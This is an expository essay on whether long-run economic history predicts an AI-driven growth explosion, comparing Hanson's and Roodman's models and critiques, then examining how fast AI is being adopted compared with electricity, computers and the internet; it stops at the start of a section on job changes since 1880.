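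Growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity. The demographer Ronald Lee published a related model in 1988 in which growth keeps getting faster but output is finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that common models of self-improving AI conflate two very different kinds of explosive growth, and that growth is therefore somewhat less likely to reach infinity at a fixed date than those models suggest.

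### Hanson's three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted a different kind of model to 54 estimates of world product since two million BC. He assumed that the economy grows at a constant rate for a long time until a faster mode of growth takes over. Three modes were enough to fit the series with an average error of 1.7%. The table gives the figures from his May 2000 revision, with the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

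| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Times faster than the previous mode | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 AD | 144 | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry looks strange, since factories had existed for more than two centuries by 2020. It follows from how Hanson joins the modes. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is

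(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. The number *a* controls how abruptly one mode replaces the other. When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. When *a* is above 1, the modes compete, as farmers and hunters competed for land, and the larger one soon determines the total. When *a* is below 1, they help each other, as industry helped farming by supplying machinery, and the change is gradual. A third mode can be added by combining it with the result of the first two in the same formula.

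The total grows at an average of the two modes' rates, with weights *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*, so we can calculate how long each transition takes in Hanson's model. For farming, *a* is 2.4, and the new mode's weight went from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years. For industry, *a* is 0.094, and the same change takes about 430 years, centred on 2020. Although the farming transition took far more calendar years, Hanson calls it the sharper one because it took less than three of farming's own doubling times, whereas the industrial transition takes nearly 70 of industry's.

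To estimate the speed of the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so the ratios in the table give

329 / 152 ≈ 2.2 weeks

329 / 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks

329 / 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks

Hanson's unrounded figures give 2.1 instead of 2.2 for the first. He described the result as "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the abstract of the later version, from October 2000, he writes more cautiously that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years". That is consistent with the earlier range of 9 to 16 days.

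The precision of the forecast depends on the formula. Hanson also tried adding up exponential modes, which took four of them and fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. By the same reasoning, the next doubling time would be about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, a roughly 80-fold range. Hanson preferred the CES version partly because the simple sum needed an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, that was hard to interpret. That is a fair reason, but choosing between two such similar fits should not make anyone much more certain about the future.

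### Did the model predict the twentieth century?

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and then forecasting the next hundred years. In his series, world product grew by a factor of 37 between 1900 and 2000. The simple sum predicted 35. The CES version predicted only 22, mainly because it had industry taking over in about 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of industry's final doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full data. Hanson concluded that the model was less reliable about dates than about growth rates.

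The finding about dates seems right. The finding about rates is weaker than it sounds, because it compares two estimates from the same model. Both estimates describe a rate that no one has observed, since the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years.

The estimate of twentieth-century growth also depends on an adjustment for new kinds of goods. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, which includes an extra fourfold rise since 1800 to account for them. That is one extra doubling per century, so without it the estimate would be about 18-fold growth instead of 37-fold. Roodman left the adjustment out of his data because goods had also become better and more varied before 1800, and nobody has measured by how much.

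Growth since Hanson wrote *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* provides another test of his model. He described the world as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, and his fitted figures imply that output would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. In Roodman's data it only doubled, and even with DeLong's adjustment it would have grown about 2.3-fold. Output had doubled about every 14 or 15 years between 1950 and 1973, so the doubling time has been getting longer, not shorter as the model implies.

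Hanson's dates for the next jump vary more than his rates. If each mode lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the growth of animal brains as a guide gives 2072. A slightly different way of counting doublings moves all the dates to between 2067 and 2120. The first two forecasts have already failed, and the rest are too far apart to be much help in planning for a particular decade.

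### Roodman's road to 2047

Roodman's model replaces the separate modes with one rule, that growth depends on the size of the economy, and adds random shocks. The version of the paper he posted in May 2026 keeps the 2020 text and uses data up to 2019. He estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so it is well above zero.

Any *B* above zero leads to infinity at a finite date, and a short calculation shows why. Roodman's estimate of *s* is 0.000147 when gross world product is in billions of 1990 dollars. In 2019 output was 73,640 billion, so the size-dependent part of growth was

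0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 0.071

or about 7% a year. At that rate, and with growth still accelerating, the next doubling would take about 8.1 years. Each later doubling would take 68% as long as the one before, because 2^(−0.552) is about 0.68. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

8.1 + 5.5 + 3.8 + 2.6 + … = 8.1 / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 25 years

This puts the explosion in about 2045. When Roodman includes the random shocks and the small remaining term, the median year is 2047. He gives a 95% range of 16 years either way and puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10^69.

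These tiny odds assume that the model is correct. One reason to doubt it is that growth in 2019 was 2.9%, less than half of what the formula requires. Roodman's model predicts growth from the level of output and does not account for recent growth rates. If the same curve started from the actual growth rate in 2019, it would reach infinity in the early 2080s.

Roodman tried several versions of the data, all of which led to an explosion.

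| Data | Estimate of *B* | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with a value for every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| World output since one million BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with a value for every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |

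The last row shows how much the fall in birth rates matters. The projected date of the explosion has also tended to move later as data are added. When Roodman stopped the preferred series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Extending the series to 2019 moved it to 2047, so the explosion was only three years closer after 19 years. With DeLong's series up to 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

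### Two surprises in opposite directions

In Roodman's test of surprise, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was unexpectedly high given the earlier data. He writes in his plain-language account that output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 was unexpectedly low.

Together, the two runs suggest that the model is missing something, though either alone could be luck. If the shocks were independent, a high value wouldn't help predict the next one. Roodman tested this for the preferred fit to all the data and found a pattern that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The percentiles climb from 1820 to 1913, then fall at every date from 1960. Growth seems to have had fast and slow eras lasting about a century, which a model with independent shocks can't reliably produce.

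The model also does poorly on the distant past. When Roodman fitted it to data going back a million years and simulated history from the start of that period, about 98% of the simulated economies never took off. When he started in 10,000 BCE, almost all of them did. He suggests that people living after a takeoff would naturally look back on an unlikely history, but also that the model is incomplete. For example, language may have changed how inventions spread, so the model probably shouldn't use the same parameters before and after it.

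### What could infinity mean?

Nobody in this debate expects infinite output, but the case for taking Roodman's curve seriously is that ordinary economic theory leads to a similar curve. His example starts with one unit each of technology, labour, machines and skills, which together produce one unit of output. If people double the labour, machines and skills, output doubles. If they also double technology, those inputs become twice as productive, so output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, they can add four units of everything, including technology. Each then triples from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36.

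The standard growth models of the 1950s avoid this spiral by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich people become. That assumption fits the United States, where output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman objects that the models don't explain this steadiness because they assume it. He has a point, but two centuries of steady growth are still evidence against a spiral, even if unexplained. A theory that easily explains acceleration also has to explain why growth in the richest countries has not accelerated.

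Other researchers read the same curves as signs of a turning point. Roodman quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who think that infinities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that population growth was clearly faster than exponential until about 1970, when the growth rate peaked. Korotayev, who studies regularities in world history, expects the pace of change to slow after such a point. A curve heading for infinity has to break somewhere, but its shape does not show what comes next, so it is compatible with opposite forecasts.

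Roodman shows how sensitive the outcome is by adding natural resources to a simulated economy. Production uses up the resources, and sunlight slowly replenishes them. Growth accelerates as before, but the boom exhausts the resources and output collapses almost to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people would presumably respond to the shortage. He concludes that the long-run economy is unstable and could rise or fall dramatically, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a rise.

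### How good is the early record?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined the claim that growth has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming. He found very little evidence for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

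Kremer's figures for those years come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and DeLong, Hanson and Roodman all rely on the same estimates. Their three models fit different curves to largely the same early guesses, so their agreement about the distant past adds little evidence. McEvedy and Jones themselves joked that they had "not often" just pulled numbers out of the sky. A research note for *What We Owe the Future* considered six population datasets and described the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work".

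The table shows how fast population grew according to Roodman's series, which uses McEvedy and Jones up to 1400.

| Period | Population (millions) | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 15,500 years |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 to 7 | 2,100 years |
| 4000–1000 BCE | 7 to 50 | 1,100 years |
| 1000–200 BCE | 50 to 150 | 500 years |
| 200 BCE–600 CE | 150 to 200 | 1,900 years |
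| 600–1500 | 200 to 438 | 800 years |
| 1500–1820 | 438 to 1,042 | 260 years |
| 1820–1960 | 1,042 to 3,042 | 90 years |
| 1960–2019 | 3,042 to 7,620 | 45 years |

Taken at face value, the record shows that farming sped up growth enormously, but over thousands of years. Even in the fastest ancient period, population grew by only 0.14% a year, so a village of 1,000 would have gained about 40 people in a generation. Growth then slowed for eight centuries and did not clearly exceed its ancient peak until after 1500.

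A modest error in the population estimate for the year 1 could remove the acceleration between the ancient and medieval worlds. In these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and about every 1,100 years from then until 1500. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 252 million instead of 168 million, the doubling times would be about 1,700 and 1,900 years, and growth would have slowed slightly. An error of this size is plausible, since Roodman cites an uncertainty of 75% either way for that date.

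Roodman checked what happens if the old figures are wrong. Lowering them all, with larger cuts to older figures, moved the median date of the explosion to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043, so a consistent bias would not matter much. But these checks don't test the error in the previous paragraph, in which the figure for one important date is too low compared with those on either side.

### One acceleration or several?

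Garfinkel's second objection is that the faster growth of the last few centuries may have come from a single transition around the Industrial Revolution. A one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a trend of accelerating growth dating back to the first farmers. He also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates the role of invention in early growth. Ancient farmers could feed more people without new inventions, by clearing land or adopting a neighbour's crops.

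Some of Garfinkel's evidence comes from radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists count the dated remains, such as charcoal and bone, from each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. In several regions these counts show isolated periods of rapid growth, and the researchers who compiled them often link this growth to the start of intensive farming. If the jumps happened at different times in different regions, adding them together would make world growth look smooth. Garfinkel considers these datasets better grounded than the world estimates, and they are at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration.

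Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a reply beneath Garfinkel's post that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, because they show slower growth than the trend would suggest. He thought this should make people more uncertain, but no more inclined to believe that growth came in separate jumps.

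He was also sceptical of the radiocarbon counts. People who take up farming live differently and leave different things behind, so the number of remains per person may change at exactly the time researchers want to measure. A process with random shocks also produces occasional bursts of growth by itself, so someone who draws a line at the start of each burst will always find two periods with different growth rates.

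Christiano's main argument is that a model with three exponential periods fits poorly for its complexity. It needs three growth rates and two dates for the changes between them, so it should fit better than a simpler model just because it has more numbers to adjust, but he thinks it fits the years after 1500 terribly. Those are the best-measured years, and growth kept speeding up through most of them instead of settling at a new rate. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like two neat exponentials, especially when new methods reach countries at different times. The spread of American crops such as potatoes and maize also gave population a boost that may never recur.

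In the same discussion, Roodman thought Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. Garfinkel focused on growth proportional to size (a *B* of 1), but Roodman's own estimate is about half that, and any value above zero still produces acceleration. Roodman also wanted an explicit statistical model, because without one it is unclear what evidence would count against the claim that growth was "roughly" proportional to size. But he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and he particularly liked the radiocarbon evidence.

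The dispute matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because Hanson believes in separate jumps and still expects another one, even faster than Roodman's curve would suggest for the next few decades. But someone who thinks there was only one jump, or that the jumps are over, will reach a very different conclusion from the same history. Holden Karnofsky has used the pattern to argue that this century may be unusually important, but in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the last five centuries, though it may overstate the fit for the ten thousand years before them.

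### What a few jumps can support

Hanson's four modes provide only three jumps in speed, and one of these compares the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains, a different quantity. As a rough calculation, suppose the logarithms of the three ratios in his table are independent draws from one bell curve. The standard 95% range for the next draw then gives a doubling time of between 3 days and 8 weeks. Using only the two jumps that compare output with output widens the range to between about 50 minutes and 12 years. The upper end is slower than the industrial mode, so two jumps are not enough to show that the next mode would be faster.

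These ranges also depend on the assumption that there will be another mode. The record contains no cases where a jump was due but didn't happen, because nobody can identify such a case without already knowing what causes jumps. But von Foerster's curve shows that a pattern can hold for two thousand years and then end within a decade, when people change their behaviour in a way unprecedented in the data.

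The history of growth does support a weaker claim, that another large acceleration over the next century or two has more than a negligible chance. World output has sped up greatly at least once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and probably also after people began to farm. People in 1700 who assumed that growth would stay at its historical rate were badly wrong, and it would be a mistake to assume now that growth must stay at about 3% a year. But we can't reliably predict from the record when another acceleration would come or how fast it would be, and the record can't show that AI would cause it. That last claim needs a causal argument, such as Tom Davidson's account of how machines that replace workers could speed up growth.

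A jump might also be nearly invisible at first. In Hanson's illustration of the next transition, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in one year and by 6% in the next. If growth started at 3% a year, the second increase would add less than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody would notice so small a change at the time, given that world output fell by 0.7% in 2009 during a financial crisis and rose by 5.8% in 2010 during the recovery. Within six years of the second increase, Hanson's imagined economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. If anything like this happened, there would be very little warning in gross world product, and people would have to look for earlier signs in how firms and households were using the new technology.

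## How quickly do new technologies spread, and is AI spreading faster?

People had steam engines, electric motors and computers for decades before any of them raised national productivity much. Diffusion, the spread of a technology among people, firms and countries, is usually slow, and economists have a fairly good explanation of why. Whether AI will spread slowly too depends on how much of that explanation applies to it.

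### Why the benefits come late

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term "general-purpose technologies" in 1995. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain that a feedback loop distinguishes these technologies from merely useful inventions. For example, a better electric motor makes it worthwhile to design new machine tools. Those tools increase demand for motors, which pays for better motors.

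The loop is slow because users have to do much of the inventing themselves, which economists call co-invention. A hospital that buys electronic medical records also has to work out new routines for its nurses, doctors and billing staff. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of American hospitals in which the savings took several years to appear. Hospitals in cities with many health technology workers gained the most. Six years after adopting the records, hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit from them.

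Co-invention can make a firm look less productive at first. Suppose ten of a firm's hundred workers spend a year redesigning how it handles orders. The firm sells about a tenth less for the same wages, so its measured productivity falls, although it has built something valuable that doesn't appear in its accounts. Productivity rises once the new system works. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

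Simple uses need less co-invention and can spread much sooner. Agrawal and colleagues re-examine data from 2000 on 86,879 American workplaces. Email and web browsing were slightly more common outside the big cities, where people had more to gain from cheap long-distance communication. Complicated internet systems for managing a firm's stock or customers were more common in large cities, where experts were easier to hire. Measures of how the internet spread would therefore have differed greatly depending on which kind of use they counted.

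### Rebuilding the factory

The standard example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use. According to History News Network's retelling of David's account, owners arranged factories on several floors around the engine.

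*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed from steam to electric power between 1880 and 1930. Owners typically began by replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was. Next they used several smaller motors, each driving a short shaft for a group of machines, so that one group could stop while the others ran. Finally they put a separate motor on each machine.

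Only this last step made the shafts unnecessary. Without them, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Cranes could move materials overhead, where the belts had been. Devine considers the energy savings less important than the extra output that firms got from the same workers and capital.

American factories took about forty years to get half their mechanical power from electric motors. Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of that power. David thought the delay was mostly reasonable. A working steam plant was worth keeping until it wore out, electricity was expensive until the utilities grew, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design factories for it. Fast-growing industries often switched first because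 they were building new plants anyway.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War, and they attribute this to the new electric factories. By David's calculation, the growth in motor capacity accounts statistically for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s. Other causes could explain the rest, and a statistical association can't prove that the motors were responsible for their half. David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, stresses that such a transition is contingent and depends on what happened earlier, which is a good reason not to assume that another technology will also take forty years.

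### Are the delays getting shorter?

Crafts, whose figures for British growth appeared earlier, estimated in a 2004 paper that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity between 1800 and 1830. It added about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, after high-pressure engines had improved. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that information technology added about 0.8 points a year in the United States from 1974 to 1995 and 1.5 points from 1995 to 2004. In a 2002 comparison, Crafts concluded that even before the mid-1990s computers had contributed far more to growth than steam had at a similar stage, and at least as much as electricity.

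| Technology | Starting point | Period of strongest effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's improved engine, 1769 | 1850–1870 | 80–100 years |
| Electricity in American factories | First public power stations, about 1881 | The 1920s | 40–50 years |
| Computing in the United States | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1995–2004 | 25–35 years |

The delays seem to be shrinking, but there are only three cases, and the length of the last delay depends heavily on the starting date. If we date computing from the first commercial machines of about 1951 instead, the delay is 45 to 55 years, no shorter than for electricity.

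In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin estimated average lags ranging from more than a century for steamships to less than ten years for the internet.

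These lags measure when a technology arrives, but a country can get a technology early and still use little of it. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Rich countries can differ widely too. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites research showing that American firms invested more in computers than European firms did and adopted them faster and more effectively.

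The first kind of lag has nearly vanished for chatbots, at least where people have internet access and the service is legal. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that three years after ChatGPT's launch, India had more than twice as many users as the United States. It is harder to find out how much they use it for.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

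Their argument separates several stages that people tend to treat as one. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Diffusion begins with early adopters, perhaps individuals who use the product to make simple apps. Adaptation comes later, when people and organisations change what they do to take advantage of the technology. For software, this might mean programs made to suit each user.

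The stages run at different speeds. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but products take longer because they must also be reliable, and developers often learn how a product fails only by watching people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which needed many years of gradually expanding road trials. Adaptation is slower still because it involves contracts, professional habits, regulation and decisions about who is liable for mistakes, which more computing power does little to speed up.

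"AI as Normal Technology" predicts particular caution where errors are dangerous. One of its examples is a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test the next product slowly.

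The mechanism is plausible, and it resembles co-invention closely enough for the history of electrification to be relevant. It is also testable. If adaptation is the bottleneck, the number of people who try AI could rise very quickly while the amount of work done differently rises slowly.

### AI against computers and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) is the most careful comparison with earlier technologies. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The paper draws on a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, with questions modelled on those the government asked about computers from 1984 to 2003. It compares the technologies by years since each one's first mass-market product. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives the starting dates as August 1981 for the personal computer (the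 IBM PC), April 1995 for the internet (when it opened to commercial traffic) and November 2022 for generative AI (ChatGPT).

Generative AI spread about twice as fast as the internet and the personal computer, measured by the share of people who used it in the first few years. According to The Harvard Gazette (2024), nearly 40% of adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three.

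It is less certain that AI use at work has spread faster than earlier technologies did. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that it had spread as fast as the personal computer, while the final version found that it had spread faster. The earlier version estimated that 23% of workers in late 2024 had used AI at work in the previous week, and the final version raised that estimate to 27%.

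The starting dates also matter, though probably less than one might fear. Apple was selling a successful home computer in 1977, so the personal computer arguably took seven years to reach 20%. If we date generative AI from 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to its model GPT-3, it took about four years to reach 40%, which is still faster. The result would change only if we dated AI from the research of the 1950s, and then we should probably date computers from their early research too.

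A bigger problem, as in the comparison with literacy, is that ChatGPT was free and its users already had what they needed to use it. The IBM PC started at $1,565 in 1981, and an electric motor needed wiring and a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this objection. They add that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend with each technology, and that on some measures AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer. The low price will speed up AI's spread, so there is no reason to adjust the adoption figures to remove its effect. But becoming an AI user shows much less commitment than buying a computer did.

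Older people provide a rough check, since they usually take up new devices late. Epoch AI found that about 34% of American voters aged 65 or over had used an AI service in the past week. A similar share of that age group was online in 2007, twelve years after the internet opened to commercial traffic, whereas AI reached that level in three years.

### What counts as using AI?

Figures from the newest American surveys range from 6% to 62%, depending on the question. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from the survey behind the comparison with computers, and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* follows that survey's figures for working hours. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll about chatbots. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026)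 reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* uses polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos.

| What the survey counted | Result in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI at all | 62% (May) | Bick and colleagues |
| Adults who use chatbots | About 50% (February) | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Workers who use AI in their job | 50% (February) | Tech Newsday |
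| Workers who use generative AI in their job | 45% (May) | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39% (second quarter) | FRED Blog |
| Adults who use AI at least six days a week | 19% (August) | Edelman |
| Workers who use AI daily in their job | 13% (February) | Tech Newsday |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% (second quarter) | FRED Blog |

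These figures are all accurate, but only the first few would support the claim that AI has spread faster than any earlier technology. Much of the use is also light. In a March 2026 poll, 62% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it only for one or two quick tasks (Ipsos, 2026).

Surveys can also undercount AI use because people don't always notice when they are using it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults never use a chatbot, yet 60% read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

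In their survey, Bick and colleagues also showed each worker the ten most important tasks for that occupation and asked which ones the person did and which ones AI regularly helped with. More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% of tasks had rates above 50%. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents for technical information, while nobody reported using AI to help drive a truck. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

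AI use also varies among people with the same job. In four out of ten occupations, between 20% and 50% of workers used AI, so its usefulness for the job can't be the only thing that determines who uses it. Bick and colleagues find that people who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, and that people whose work includes one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suggest that workers make a one-off effort to learn the tool and then find more uses for it. If so, AI use will grow as workers gain experience, even without new users.

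So far, though, most of the growth in AI use at work has come from new users. According to FRED Blog, the share of workers who had used generative AI in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers suggests that a typical user's AI use rose only from about 15% of their working hours to 16%.

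The share of working hours that involve AI is the closest measure we have to electric motors' share of factory power. Motors were still below 5% eighteen years after the first power stations, then went from 5% to 50% in about two decades, doubling their share about every six years. AI's share of working hours passed 4% within two years of ChatGPT's launch and has been doubling about every three years. If that pace continued, half of all working hours would involve AI by about 2034.

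That is a crude extrapolation from less than two years of data, and the two shares measure different things. A motor replaced the steam engine's power completely, but someone who spends an hour with a chatbot still does much of the work. Even so, it suggests that AI is spreading faster than electricity did in depth of use as well as in number of users.

Adults seem to have used AI more often in 2026. Edelman reports that the share who use it at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, far more than sampling error could explain. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 52% to 65% of adults in the three months to May. We can't yet tell whether use has kept rising at that speed, because several questions changed for the October survey, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). Use at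 work has not grown in every survey, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one in which it fell.

### Counting firms

Results vary even more between surveys of firms than between surveys of people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers were using generative AI at work. In a third survey, of senior leaders, the firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force, according to TechInformed.

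Much of the gap between 18% and 78% could come from differences in firm size. Suppose 18 firms with 100 workers each have adopted AI and 82 firms with six workers each have not. Then 18% of firms have adopted it, but they employ 1,800 of the 2,292 workers, or 79%. The Federal Reserve note also mentions differences in the survey questions and in what respondents know. For example, a chief executive may count a pilot project that most of the staff don't know about.

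Firms that have adopted AI differ greatly in how much they use it. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of its business customers generate 8.3 times as much text and code per user as typical firms, and that the gap is widening. The figure comes from a company that sells AI, and more output is not always more useful, but the gap fits the idea that co-invention is difficult and that some firms are much better at it than others.

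Executives expect only a modest increase in AI adoption over the next three years, according to a survey of firms in seven countries between May and July 2026, summarised by Stanford Digital Economy Lab. A net 4% of firms expected to move from using no AI to using some, and in most of the countries firms even forecast a fall in the use of generative AI. Managers don't have a strong record of forecasting technology, so the survey is better evidence of their present plans than of adoption in 2029.

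### Can people go around the institutions?

The writer Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One of his main objections is that people do not wait for institutions to approve AI. Doctors and lawyers had started asking chatbots for help on their own, even though Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution in fields like theirs.

Surveys support him on this. Among Americans who had used AI in the past week, Epoch AI found that 36% had used it for work, but only about 18% said their employer provided a chatbot. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) likewise found that half of those who use AI for work rely on free or personal accounts. Machinists in a steam-powered factory could not have brought in their own motors in this way.

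Narayanan and Kapoor answer, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that instant access to a tool is different from meaningful integration. A new feature could reach every ChatGPT user on the same day, but they won't necessarily use it. Epoch AI noted in December 2025 that only a small fraction of users regularly used the slower "reasoning" modes, which were among the main advances of the previous year. A doctor who consults a chatbot privately may make better decisions but can't change how the hospital admits patients, keeps records or assigns blame. Alexander seems right about access, the first stage of diffusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about integration, the stage that took longest with electricity.

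Another objection is that the word "normal" is too broad. If it covers electricity, which remade industry and home life, it is hard to say what would make AI abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they mean "normal" in contrast to the expectation of superintelligence, and that a worldview can easily seem true by definition to people who already hold it. That is a reasonable reply, but it leaves the timing vague. If AI use rose to half of all working hours by 2034, that would take about twelve years from ChatGPT's launch, compared with about forty for motors to supply half of factory power. Supporters could call that pace normal because it took more than a decade, while critics could point out that motors took about three times as long and call it abnormal.

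Narayanan and Kapoor were also surprised when their essay gained readers after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, because they thought one product should not change anyone's mind about the long-run course of AI. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 do not refute their account of diffusion, since a better model belongs to the invention stage. The new models could still weaken that account if they speed up the later stages.

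The most serious challenge to the comparison with electricity is probably that AI could do some of the work of adapting firms to use it. Factory owners had to wait for architects and engineers to learn how to design buildings for electric motors, whereas an AI system might be able to rewrite a firm's software, plan its new routines and train its staff. New firms might then overtake old ones quickly, much as fast-growing industries electrified first because they had no old plant to protect. Courts, regulators and safety trials would still take time, but many businesses have little to do with them.

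For now, people still have to do most of the work of redesigning an organisation, because it is very open-ended and current AI systems struggle with open-ended tasks. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. In a related test in October, leading models could handle well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts of the job.

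## Has AI already changed work and output at an unusual rate?

If AI were already taking over or speeding up much of people's work, the mix of jobs should be shifting quickly and each hour of work should produce much more. Companies should also be spending heavily on the equipment AI needs. The United States has long records of all three, so we can compare the last few years with earlier upheavals.

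### How the mix of jobs has changed since 1880

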